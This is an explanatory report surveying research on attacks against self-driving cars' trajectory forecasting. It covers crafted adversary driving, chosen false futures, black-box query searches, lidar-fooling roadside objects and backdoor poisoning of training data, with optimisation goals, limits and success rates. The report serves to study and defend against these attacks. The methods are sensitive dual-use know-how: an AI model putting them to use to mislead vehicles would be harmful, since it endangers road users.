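# How a corrupted forecast of one vehicle can cause unsafe decisions across traffic

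## How self-driving cars forecast other vehicles and plan around them

Other road users move while a self-driving car is driving, so its software estimates where each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Researchers call this task trajectory prediction, and the estimate is a forecast. A second piece of software, the planner, uses the forecast to choose the car's own path and speed. If the forecast is wrong, the planner may brake for a car that isn't going to cut in, or fail to brake for one that is. Most wrong forecasts are unintentional, but since about 2022 researchers have also studied adversaries who cause them on purpose.

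*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) describes a case with three cars. Car A, the adversary, follows a crafted trajectory, which is a path that looks like normal driving but is computed to make a forecasting model err. Car C observes A, and C's neural network forecasts that A will accelerate and move in between B and C. According to the paper, this forecast may cause the nearby cars to make unsafe decisions, such as accelerating or even leaving their lanes.

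The paper presents this case in a captioned drawing. Tan and colleagues took 100 scenarios from each of two datasets of recorded urban driving and measured how close the model's forecast came to the one the adversary wanted. They did not pass those forecasts to a planner, and no car reacted to them. The conclusion describes the design of false forecasts that may push nearby vehicles into unsafe decisions as future work. The paper gives a reason for steering a forecast towards a chosen future (a targeted attack) instead of making it as wrong as possible. A forecast that is merely very wrong might place A in some other lane where it threatens nobody.

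### From sensors to steering

The traditional design splits driving among separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. A detector finds the objects in that data, and a tracker links the detections over time to record each object's path. The forecasting model extends those paths into the future. The planner discards any candidate path for the car that would meet another vehicle's forecast path, picks one of the rest, and sends it to a controller that works the steering, throttle and brakes. The car repeats this cycle several times a second, so a false forecast in one cycle may be gone in the next.

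*Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper accompanying a dataset of recorded traffic that many forecasting researchers use, describes forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning.

Mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that forecasting models rely on the last 10 to 20 recorded positions of each object, and that a tracker sometimes produces "ghost" tracks of objects that do not exist. The forecasting model then predicts a path for the ghost, and the planner may make room for it. Training does little to prepare a model for this because developers usually train on clean recorded paths, while the paths tracked on the road are noisy or have gaps.

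### The forecast as a function

The definition in Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, covers the whole scene at once. Take $N$ road users, or "agents". The state $x_i^t$ of agent $i$ at time step $t$ holds its position and often its velocity, acceleration and heading. Write $X^t = (x_1^t, \ldots, x_N^t)$ for the states of all agents at that step. The model $M_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, takes the last $H$ steps up to the present (step 0) and returns the next $T$:

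$$\hat{Y} = (\hat{Y}^1, \ldots, \hat{Y}^T) = M_\theta(X^{-H+1}, \ldots, X^0)$$

The hat marks an estimate of $Y$, which is what the agents actually go on to do. Many models also take a road map as input.

This function doesn't give the model access to drivers' intentions, so C infers what A will do from the surroundings and from A's observed motion, which A's driver controls. Because the function takes in the histories of all agents together, A's driving can in principle also change C's forecast for B.

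How much past and future a model handles depends largely on the dataset its developers chose.

| Dataset | Observed history | Forecast horizon | Sampling rate | Positions in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2 s | 3 s | 10 per second | 20 / 30 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 per second | 50 / 60 |
| nuScenes | up to 2 s | 6 s | 2 per second | 4 / 12 |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 1 s | 8 s | 10 per second | about 10 / 80 |

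The Argoverse 2 row is based on *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026), and the Argoverse 1 and nuScenes rows are based on *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023). The Waymo row is based on *RetroMotion* (2025), which presents a forecasting model trained on that data. The Waymo format has the longest forecast relative to the observed motion, with eight seconds predicted from one second observed. A car at 50 km/h covers about 110 metres in those eight seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the dataset, argues that the long horizon is necessary for safe and human-like planning but acknowledges that it makes the task harder.

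### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate the literature. For a single agent, average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and real position over all future steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^t - y^t \rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^T - y^T \rVert$$

If the error in a nuScenes forecast grows steadily from half a metre at the first of its 12 steps to six metres at the last, its average displacement error (ADE) is 3.25 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 6 metres. Researchers also report the miss rate, which is the share of forecasts whose endpoint is more than a set distance, often two metres, from the true endpoint.

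None of these numbers includes the direction of the error, which can matter more for planning than its size. Tan and colleagues give the width of an urban lane as 3.7 metres and that of an average car as about 1.7 metres, which leaves one metre on either side of a car in the middle of its lane. A forecast with a displacement error of two metres still places A in its own lane if the error is along the road, but if the error is sideways, it places A's body across the line, in the space C was about to use.

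### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and its past motion often doesn't show which. Many models therefore predict several possible futures for each agent, each with a probability. *RetroMotion*, for example, predicts six.

Benchmarks usually score such a set by its best member. The measures minADE and minFDE compare the real path with the closest of the $K$ forecasts and ignore the others. A model can therefore score well while giving most of its probability to a future that never happens, but the planner has to act before the real path is known. Trajectron++, one of the two models that Tan and colleagues attacked, also produces several futures with probabilities. They kept only the most probable one, so their results don't show how a planner that weighs all the futures would perform.

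### Separate and joint forecasts

When there are several agents, a model can forecast each one separately (a "marginal" forecast) or forecast combinations of futures that belong together. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car merging into a busy road. The cars behind slow down if it pushes in and keep their speed if it waits. Separate forecasts can combine the merging car pushing in with the other cars keeping their speed, and so predict a crash that the drivers would avoid.

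The difference shows up in the scoring. Let $d_{n,k}$ be the average displacement error of agent $n$ in future $k$. The per-agent measure picks the best future for each agent and then averages over agents, while the joint measure averages over agents first and then picks one future for the whole scene:

$$\text{minADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\min_k d_{n,k} \qquad \text{JADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} d_{n,k}$$

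Suppose a model predicts two possible futures for a pair of cars. In the first, it is half a metre wrong about one car and four metres wrong about the other, and in the second the errors are swapped. The per-agent score uses the best forecast for each car separately, so it is 0.5 metres even though neither future is close to right for both cars. The joint score averages the two cars' errors within a single future, so it is 2.25 metres. Weng and colleagues found that the joint error was often about twice the per-agent error across the methods they tested, though they used recordings of pedestrians, not cars.

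*RetroMotion* compares separate and joint forecasts for vehicles. Its model first makes separate forecasts, then reworks them into joint forecasts for pairs of interacting agents. Scoring the separate forecasts as if they were joint lowered mean average precision (which rewards high confidence in futures close to the truth) by about a quarter, from 0.2441 to 0.1797. The final displacement error rose only slightly, from 1.87 to 2.01. So the separate forecasts put the vehicles in roughly the right places but were much worse at ranking which combination of moves to expect.

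Joint forecasting requires much more computation as agents are added. With six futures per agent, two agents have 36 combinations and eight have almost 1.7 million, which is why *RetroMotion* forecasts jointly only in pairs. In *MotionLM*, which presents a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) nonetheless argue that separate forecasts are not enough for a planner, because they leave out how one agent's action depends on another's. They also warn that a model may learn that a leading car and the car behind it tend to slow down together without learning which one makes the other slow down. That distinction matters for tracing how one car's mistake affects the next. *MotionLM* lets each forecast action depend only on earlier ones, which removes some of the confusion, but Seff and colleagues do not claim that it learns causes.

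### Systems with no visible forecast

All of this assumes a forecast that engineers can inspect, which newer systems may not have. In "end-to-end" driving, developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving path together, adjusting every stage to reduce errors in the final path.

Driving systems trained end to end can still forecast other vehicles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how these systems use intermediate tasks such as forecasting. Some forecast other vehicles only during training, to improve what the network learns, and output only the car's own path on the road. Others keep the intermediate results visible while driving, which helps with debugging and safety monitoring but can slow the system down. A third group uses "latent world models", networks that predict how the scene will develop in the form of internal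 numbers that can't be read directly as positions. The survey warns that errors in such predictions can be hard to diagnose, and may be worst in the rare situations where planning most depends on the predictions.

The companies have moved towards end-to-end training at different speeds. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla dropped its explicit modular approach, even though its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that modules were much easier to debug. Waymo also trains end to end but keeps large components. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component turns sensor data into objects, another interprets unusual scenes, and a "World Decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The components exchange learned numerical codes as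 well as explicit lists of objects.

In August 2026, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's remedy, a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. How well this layer protects against a false forecast depends on the source of its predictions about other vehicles. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the World Decoder also produces signals for this check.

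A forecast hidden inside the network probably doesn't hinder an adversary much, because a car that makes room for A still acts on some expectation about A. Experiments are needed to show how heavily planners rely on forecasts at all. The hidden forecast hinders the defender more, since there may be no list of predicted positions to compare with what A then does.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and cascades

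In their caption, Tan and colleagues mention a false forecast only in car C, but they describe "nearby moving cars" as making unsafe decisions. A false forecast in one car can lead to unsafe decisions by nearby cars in more than one way.

Suppose B drives ahead of C, and C speeds up to close the gap before A can enter it. C is the misled car because it plans from the false forecast. Its acceleration is a direct effect, an unsafe move by a car that itself received the corrupted information. B then detects C approaching too fast from behind, correctly forecasts its motion, and swerves out of the lane. B's swerve is an indirect effect, an unsafe move by a vehicle that received only true information, caused by another vehicle's reaction. A chain that contains at least one indirect effect is a cascade.

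But B may have its own forecasting model, perhaps the same one as C, and both vehicles can observe A. If A's crafted trajectory also causes B's model to predict that A will cut in, B may swerve because of that forecast. A bystander would still see C accelerate and B leave its lane, but these would be two simultaneous direct effects of A's trajectory rather than a cascade.

A simulation can distinguish the two causes. The tester gives B's planner the true future of A, leaves the false forecast in C, and runs the scene again. If B still swerves, C's reaction was enough to cause it. B must be able to respond to what C does, so the test requires a closed-loop simulation, in which each vehicle's action changes what the others observe and do next. Replaying recorded traffic would not work, because the surrounding traffic in a replay is, as Waymo puts it, "completely indifferent to your actions".

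The distinction also determines where a defence is needed. Correcting C's forecast also protects B in a cascade, but not when A has misled both cars separately.

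## How an adversary corrupts the forecast of one vehicle

In the three-car case, car A's crafted trajectory causes C's false forecast, and small changes in A's positions can be enough. An adversary can also place objects that disturb the sensor readings, or slip misleading examples into the data that developers use to train the model. Researchers have tried painted camouflage, altered map images and false radio messages as well.

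### Crafted driving

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2022) was the first study of attacks on self-driving cars through crafted driving. In its scenario, the adversary drives close to the target car and estimates how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds. Software then computes a crafted trajectory for that period and steers the adversary's vehicle exactly along it.

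The program starts from a normal recorded path and shifts each observed position a little, looking for the shifts that spoil the forecast most. Zhang and colleagues gave it six alternative goals. Two were the usual error measures, average and final displacement error. The other four measure how far the forecast moves in one direction. With $\hat{y}^t$ for the forecast position at step $t$, $y^t$ for the real one and $r^t$ for an arrow of length one pointing left, right, forwards or backwards from the car's real direction of travel, the goal is to make this average large:

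$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{y}^t - y^t)\cdot r^t$$

A forecast that moves left can look like a lane change, and one that moves backwards can look like braking.

Without limits, the program would produce unrealistic driving, so Zhang and colleagues allowed no position to move more than one metre from the original. A car in the middle of its lane therefore could not cross the line. The researchers also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. When a set of shifts $\Delta$ broke a limit, the program replaced it with $\lambda\Delta$, using the largest $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that satisfied every limit.

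The white-box version has access to the model's internals, so it can calculate which small shift of each position increases the error fastest, apply it, and repeat this up to 100 times. The black-box version receives only the model's forecasts. It tests ten candidate sets of shifts at a time and moves them towards the best ones found so far.

The tests covered three neural networks (Trajectron++, GRIP++ and FQA) and 100 scenarios from each of three datasets, two urban and one highway. White-box attacks on single forecasts raised the average displacement error by 167% and the final displacement error by 150%, making both roughly two and a half times as large as before. The directional attacks moved the forecast by an average of 2.03 metres sideways or 3.84 metres along the road. Zhang and colleagues took half a lane's width, 1.85 metres, as the shift likely to change a car's decisions, and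 62.2% of attacks exceeded it. That count seems to include shifts along the road, where 1.85 metres matters less. The black-box version did about as well on Apolloscape, one of the urban datasets, probably because it only had to search over a handful of positions on a flat road.

Keeping a forecast wrong for several seconds is harder than corrupting it once, because successive forecasts share most of the same observed positions and a single set of shifts has to work for all of them. On Apolloscape, 53.6% of single-forecast attacks passed the half-lane mark. When the attack had to cover every forecast for three seconds, only 22% did, and the average sideways shift in the forecast fell from 2.49 metres to 0.95. Limiting the adversary vehicle's movements to 20 centimetres instead of one metre also weakened the attack, but 27% of single-forecast attacks still passed the mark.

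The attack still works when the adversary has imperfect information about the traffic. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true movements of the other road users with forecasts in 75 scenarios, the attack kept 95% of its strength. It loses more strength when the adversary computes the trajectory for the wrong model. About 90% of the trajectories computed for one model also raised the error of another, but those computed for the other two models caused only about 16% as much error on Trajectron++ as on the models they were made for.

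In one case study, the adversary vehicle drives alongside the target car and stays in its own lane. Shifts of up to half a metre in the adversary's path, over three seconds, moved its forecast to the left by an average of 1.27 metres, compared with 0.18 metres in normal driving, so that the forecast path crossed the target car's. Zhang and colleagues worked out from the planning code of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, that the car would brake at 12 m/s² to try to stop before the crossing point. That exceeds both the software's limit for normal driving and what ordinary tyres usually manage on a dry road. They then ran the attack against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the simulated car braked even though the adversary never changed lanes. The average forecast shift was well under half a lane's width (1.85 metres), so shifts smaller than half a lane can be dangerous too. Zhang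 and colleagues warn of rear-end collisions but report no test with a car behind.

The same method can hide a real manoeuvre. In another case, the adversary vehicle moved into the target car's lane, but the forecasts showed it going straight, and the first warning came 2.5 seconds late. In a third, a vehicle about ten metres ahead varied its speed slightly, and the forecasts showed it slowing sharply.

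Because crafted trajectories tend to change acceleration often, Zhang and colleagues retrained the models on randomly disturbed paths and smoothed the paths before forecasting. This cut the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction, or 26% according to its results section, but increased the error in normal traffic by 11%. In the hard-brake case, the required braking fell from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still a hard stop. A simple detector that checked for uneven acceleration caught 88% of the crafted trajectories but also flagged 27% of normal ones.

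### Choosing the false future

Zhang and colleagues could choose a direction for the error, but not a place. Tan and colleagues added the place in 2023 with an attack they call TA4TP. The adversary writes down a complete false future, with a position $g^t$ for every step, and the program looks for shifts $\Delta$ that bring the forecast $\tilde{y}^t$ as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \lVert \tilde{y}^t - g^t \rVert \qquad \text{with } \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

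The weights $w_t$ set how much each step counts. Tan and colleagues made them grow towards the end of the forecast, so a forecast that strays early but ends in the right place scores better than one that starts well but ends a lane away. The limits on position, speed and acceleration come from Zhang and colleagues. The search stops when the weighted distance falls below two centimetres or after a fixed number of rounds.

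| Model and dataset | Chosen future to real path | Forecast to chosen future (100 rounds) | Time | Forecast to chosen future (10 rounds) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 2.36 m | 0.14 m | 19 s | 0.33 m | 5 s |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 1.53 m | 0.11 m | 13 s | 0.13 m | 4 s |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 m | 0.28 m | 162 s | 0.36 m | 36 s |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 m | 0.03 m | 145 s | 0.08 m | 39 s |

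The forecasts were between 0.03 and 0.28 metres from the chosen future, whereas small random disturbances of a normal path left them one to two metres away. But the computation took between 13 and 162 seconds for a trajectory that lasts two or three seconds. Even with ten rounds it was too slow to run in traffic, so Tan and colleagues suggest that an adversary could prepare a library of crafted trajectories in advance.

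Tan and colleagues also chose fairly mild target futures. A forecast that drifts steadily across one lane is off by about two metres on average, which is within the range they tested. A forecast that also accelerates, as in the three-car case, may fall outside that range. In one example, they targeted a future in which the car moved much faster than it really was, and the forecast did not reach that target without looser physical limits.

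Without any attack, Tan and colleagues report an average error of 1.3 centimetres for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.97 metres for the same model and dataset. An error of about a centimetre over three seconds would be extraordinarily good, and Tan and colleagues' paper does not explain it. The drop in the second column from the starting point in the third still shows that the forecast can be steered, but the reported distances warrant some caution.

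Tan and colleagues also tested whether surrounding traffic protects a model. They took 20 trajectories from Apolloscape and removed every vehicle except the adversary's and one other, chosen at random. With all vehicles present, the forecast ended 0.215 metres from the chosen future for GRIP++ and 0.034 metres for Trajectron++. With only two vehicles, the distances were 0.331 and 0.102 metres, so the attack was slightly easier in dense traffic. This evidence is weak, because choosing these 20 trajectories changed the Trajectron++ figure more than removing the traffic did. The average for that model over all 100 Apolloscape scenarios was 0.284 metres. Tan and colleagues say the result may be specific to their set-up. Zhang and colleagues had run a similar test for large errors, removing half or all of the other road users, and found no difference.

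In a chain of reactions, the specific false forecast matters more than the size of its error, because C will accelerate towards B only if the forecast puts A in a particular gap at a particular time. An attack can cause a large error without making a particular dangerous outcome more common in the forecasts. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that could move a vehicle's recorded positions almost freely to maximise the forecasting error. The error rose from 0.12 to 4.05 metres, but the share of forecasts in which that vehicle hit the self-driving car fell from 1.5% to 0.7%.

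### Trajectories that a real car can drive

Schumann and colleagues mainly addressed a different problem. Earlier attacks changed only the adversary vehicle's past and compared the forecast with the vehicle's original future, which it may no longer be able to follow after the change. Suppose a driver plans to turn left and adjusts the approach so that the model forecasts no turn. If the adjustment leaves the car going too fast or too far over to turn, the forecast that was supposed to be false will be correct.

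Their method therefore changes past and future together. It also adjusts the acceleration $a$ and the curvature of the path $\kappa$ instead of the positions, an approach they took from AdvDO, a 2022 attack by Cao and colleagues. A simple model of vehicle motion turns these into speed $v$ and heading $\varphi$ at each time step of length $\Delta t$, and from there into positions:

$$v^{t+1} = v^t + a^t\,\Delta t \qquad \varphi^{t+1} = \varphi^t + v^t\kappa^t\,\Delta t$$

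The attack can change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² at any step. Another term in the calculation keeps the future path within 0.9 metres of the original, so that a left turn remains a left turn.

They tested this on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, and ran the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same data. For attacks on the average displacement error, the results were:

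| Attack | Average displacement error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, past and future | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

No car can accelerate at 49 m/s², which is about five times the acceleration of gravity. Most, but not all, of the effect disappeared once the trajectories became drivable. When the adversary targeted the final position instead of the average, the last row's error rose to 0.58 metres, five times the normal figure.

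This doesn't mean that all the 2022 results showed impossible driving. The limits come from the dataset, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that extreme movements in the simulator data, which include several collisions, loosened them. The sampling rate probably also matters. Moving one recorded position by half a metre changes the acceleration calculated at that point by 4 m/s² when positions are half a second apart, as in Apolloscape and nuScenes, but by 100 m/s² when they are a tenth of a second apart, as in the simulator data. Still, the original limits weren't always strict. On Apolloscape, the dataset used in the hard-brake case, they allowed acceleration or braking of up to 9.9 m/s², about as hard as an emergency stop, compared with 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes.

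The most discouraging result for an adversary is that when the drivable attacks tried to make Trajectron++ forecast a collision that would not happen, the share of forecasts showing one rose only from 1.5% to about 2%. This was one model in one kind of left turn, with a forecast of just 1.2 seconds, so the result may not hold elsewhere. It still matters because the hard-brake case depends on a false conflict.

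Hiding a real collision worked much better. In this attack, the adversary vehicle heads for the other car while the forecast still shows it passing safely, so the adversary would be in the crash too. About 72% of the drivable trajectories led to a collision course, and the forecasts stayed as close to the original harmless path as they had been without an attack. On average, the largest change to the adversary vehicle's past positions was only five to seven centimetres, so much of the danger probably came from what the driver did after the forecast, which no model could have predicted from those positions.

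### Attacks without the model's internals

Both Tan and colleagues and Schumann and colleagues assumed a white-box adversary, who has full access to the forecasting model, but companies normally keep these models secret. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) assumed an adversary who, after each attempt, learns only whether the forecast is wrong by more than a set amount. For a false manoeuvre, that amount was two metres sideways or three metres along the road.

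Unlike the earlier searches, this one starts from a randomly disturbed trajectory that already produces the false forecast, however strange the driving looks, and works back towards the normal path. Each round first tries a step sideways, keeping about the same distance from the normal path, and then a step towards it. The program keeps a step only if the new trajectory still produces the false forecast. In one example, the distance to the normal path fell from 9.5 to 4.7 metres with the first query after the start, and was 1.2 metres after 24 queries. The search applies no physical limits to the trajectory. Li and colleagues expected a path close to normal driving to be drivable, and they checked each result against a model of vehicle motion before counting it as a success.

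The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of scenarios against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ when neither model had a map, on the same two datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. It succeeded in 41% against a version of Trajectron++ with a road map. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that a map reduced that model's average error under attack by 31%. An adversary can alter a car's recent positions but not the road, so a model that relies partly on the road is harder to mislead. Li and colleagues, who aimed only to maximise the error, increased the average displacement error to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

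The black-box method doesn't require the adversary to see inside the target's software, but they would still need that software, or a good copy, to query beforehand. Someone has to compare the forecast with the vehicle's real future to get each yes-or-no answer, and the tests allowed 1,000 queries per scenario. A car on the road doesn't publish its forecasts, and an adversary can't drive 1,000 trial approaches past it in two seconds. Li and colleagues tested the method only on recorded data, without a planner.

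### Objects beside a parked car

A real vehicle has difficulty following a computed path to within centimetres. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using an adversary vehicle parked at the roadside. The adversary places ordinary objects near the car, and laser reflections from them alter the box that the detector draws around it. The tracker registers the changes in the box as movement, and the forecasting model then predicts that the car will pull out.

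In a first trial with a test car, objects placed at random produced a false forecast, but it pointed away from the approaching car's path and posed no threat. A search over many placements found one that made the planner brake suddenly. At a higher approach speed, the same placement posed no threat. Lou and colleagues then designed a method to bring the forecast path close to the approaching car's planned path across a range of speeds. The adversary in this method has full knowledge of the detector, the tracker and the forecasting model.

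In 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%, where a collision means that a forecast crossed the car's planned path. No cars collided. With a smaller search, more than half of 400 planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The thresholds were a difference of two metres along the road or one metre sideways, so some of the "sudden" manoeuvres may have been modest. Placements computed for Trajectron++ also worked against AgentFormer, another forecasting model, but the rate was at most 31%.

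Lou and colleagues then drove a test car past a parked one 20 times, at 5 and 10 km/h. In 18 of the runs, the attack changed the planned path by more than a metre on average. They recorded the sensor data during the drive and fed it to the driving software afterwards, so the test shows that the effect also occurs with real sensors and real reflections. It doesn't show a car braking by itself, and it covered only low speeds.

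The effect is also brief, because the method targets the moment when the approaching car reaches one point on the road. In 2025, Yu, Han and colleagues looked for placements that would disturb several successive observations (*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*). They compared their method with the 2024 one in 50 nuScenes scenes over four time steps. Depending on the step, 10% to 42% of forecasts led to an overlap with the car's planned path under the 2024 method, and 38% to 64% did under the new one. The older attack also weakened sharply if the approaching car was ten centimetres from the expected point, while the newer one lost little at one metre. Against AgentFormer, the two were about equal, at 26% for the new method and 28% for the old. Yu and colleagues report only tests on recorded data.

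Duration matters for sensor attacks in general. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on these attacks and drew up rules for when an error passes from one module to the next. Under these rules, a tracker can pick up an error that appears in only some frames and fill in the gaps, but the error must appear in nearly every frame to affect a forecasting model. It must also change over time, because a constant offset looks like a parked car in a slightly different place. Once an error gets through, the forecast can make a distant threat seem closer. A false vehicle may be too far away to require braking now, while its forecast path ends right in front of the car. These rules are expert judgements, and the attack by Lou and colleagues suggests they don't always hold, because it got results by concentrating on a single moment.

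### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also corrupt a forecasting model before the car is on the road. These models learn from recorded traffic, so someone who supplies part of the recordings can teach a model to respond wrongly to one specific situation. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the situation that activates it the trigger.

*IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attack triggered by several vehicles making a set of manoeuvres at once. Each manoeuvre looks like normal driving, but the combination is rare. The adversary adds vehicles making these manoeuvres to some of the training scenes and adjusts their paths so that ordinary training pushes the model towards a false forecast. The adversary works out these adjustments on a stand-in model and needs no access to the real one. Later, accomplices perform the same manoeuvres near a car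 that uses the trained model, and the model gives a false forecast for another vehicle, for example that the car in front is about to brake hard.

With 5% of the training scenes poisoned, the optimised trigger worked in 77% to 89% of cases on AgentFormer and Trajectron++, even when the stand-in was a different model from the real one. In scenes without the trigger, the forecasts stayed within half a metre of a clean model's accuracy about 84% to 93% of the time, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks might notice little. The better of two existing defences only reduced the success rate from 89% to 85%, and it also made normal forecasts worse.

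Pourkeshavarz and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the forecast's error grew by more than a metre. They didn't report how often the forecast matched the future the adversary had chosen, and they didn't test how a planner would act on it. It is also implausible that an adversary could corrupt five per cent of the training data at a company that records its own traffic, though less so for a public dataset with many contributors.

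### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the adversary needs to know or control | How long the tests sustained the effect | Physical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted driving, Zhang and colleagues | The model's internals, or its forecasts on request | Up to 3 seconds, weaker than for a single forecast | None; one case in a simulator |
| Chosen future, Tan and colleagues | The model's internals | One forecast | None |
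| Drivable trajectories, Schumann and colleagues | The model's internals | One forecast | None |
| Yes-or-no search, Li and colleagues | Up to 1,000 answers per scenario | One forecast | None |
| Roadside objects, Lou and colleagues | Detector, tracker and forecasting model | Mainly around one point on the road | 20 passes with a real car, analysed afterwards |
| Roadside objects, Yu and colleagues | The same, or a similar model | Four successive time steps | None |
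| Poisoned data, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Part of the training data, plus several vehicles for the trigger | One forecast, but the backdoor stays in the model | None |

All seven studies used old forecasting models. FQA, GRIP++, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer appeared between 2019 and 2021, and even the 2026 attack used two of them. How newer models such as *MotionLM* would respond is an open question. Apart from the single-moment problem, the models' age is probably the biggest reason to be careful about applying these success rates to cars now on the road.

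The routes also differ in which cars they affect. Roadside objects work on a car that has a vulnerable lidar system and approaches along roughly the expected path. Crafted driving can mislead any nearby car with a similar model. With a backdoor, a manufacturer that trained on poisoned data would install the same flaw in its whole fleet, and several of its cars could brake at once for the same trigger, each because of its own false forecast.

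## How one vehicle's behaviour distorts the forecasts of others

Most of the attacks described so far target the forecast of the adversary vehicle itself. But A's crafted trajectory can also change what C's model forecasts for B, even though B is driving normally. The error spreads inside C's software without any car having to react. If C then brakes or swerves because of it, that is still a direct effect.

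### The route through the model

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, set out a scheme that most forecasting models follow. To forecast B, the model first turns B's history $X^B$ into a list of numbers $F^B$. For each of B's $n$ neighbours $j$, it then computes a second list $E^{Bj}$ from the two histories together. Researchers draw this as a graph, with vehicles as points and each $E^{Bj}$ as a line, or "edge", between two of them. The model averages the edges and combines the result with $F^B$ to produce the forecast:

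$$F^B = \psi(X^B) \qquad E^{Bj} = \xi(X^B, X^j) \qquad \bar{E}^B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} E^{Bj} \qquad \hat{Y}^B = \vartheta(F^B, \bar{E}^B)$$

The functions $\psi$, $\xi$ and $\vartheta$ are neural networks. Suppose A drifts slightly towards B's lane. B's own history is the same as before, so $F^B$ doesn't change, but the edge $E^{BA}$ does, because the model computes it partly from A's history. If B has four neighbours, a quarter of that change carries over into the average, and the last network returns a different path for B. If cars in the training data often slowed down when a neighbour drifted, the new path may show B slowing down. C's planner then prepares for B, the car ahead, to brake, although B is holding its speed.

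Many models replace the plain average with attention, which gives each neighbour a weight calculated from the histories. A change in A's past can then increase A's weight as well as alter its edge, and because the weights add up to one, the other neighbours lose whatever weight A gains. In a plain average of ten neighbours, A always has a tenth of the weight, but with attention it may have nearly all of it.

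In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021), Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues changed the recorded past of one pedestrian, and the model forecast that two others would collide. They gave only this one example and left the systematic study of such cases to future work.

### Crafted driving that changes other cars' forecasts

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on vehicles. Like the later attack by Schumann and colleagues, its attack adjusts the adversary vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead of its positions. The nuScenes recordings contain only two positions per second, too few to calculate acceleration accurately, so the program first reconstructs a denser path. It draws straight lines between the recorded positions, calculates the acceleration and curvature along them, and adjusts both until a real car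 could drive the path and still pass close to the recorded positions.

The program then searches for changes that make the forecasts as wrong as possible. It penalises paths that come close to other road users, stray more than about a metre from the original or exceed the car's physical limits. The adversary has white-box access and knows everyone's future movements. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the resulting trajectories and, on average, judged about two to break traffic rules.

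Cao and colleagues attacked two models that handle interaction differently. Trajectron++ summarises each vehicle's movement over time and the influence between vehicles in separate steps. AgentFormer uses attention across vehicles and time steps together, so one vehicle's state at one moment can directly affect another's state at a later moment. The table shows the average displacement error in metres and a version that gives more weight to road users whose forecasts matter more to the car's plan.

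| Model | Error without attack | Error under attack | Weighted error without attack | Weighted error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 3.39 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 3.81 | 1.46 | 2.24 |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 3.20 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 2.46 |

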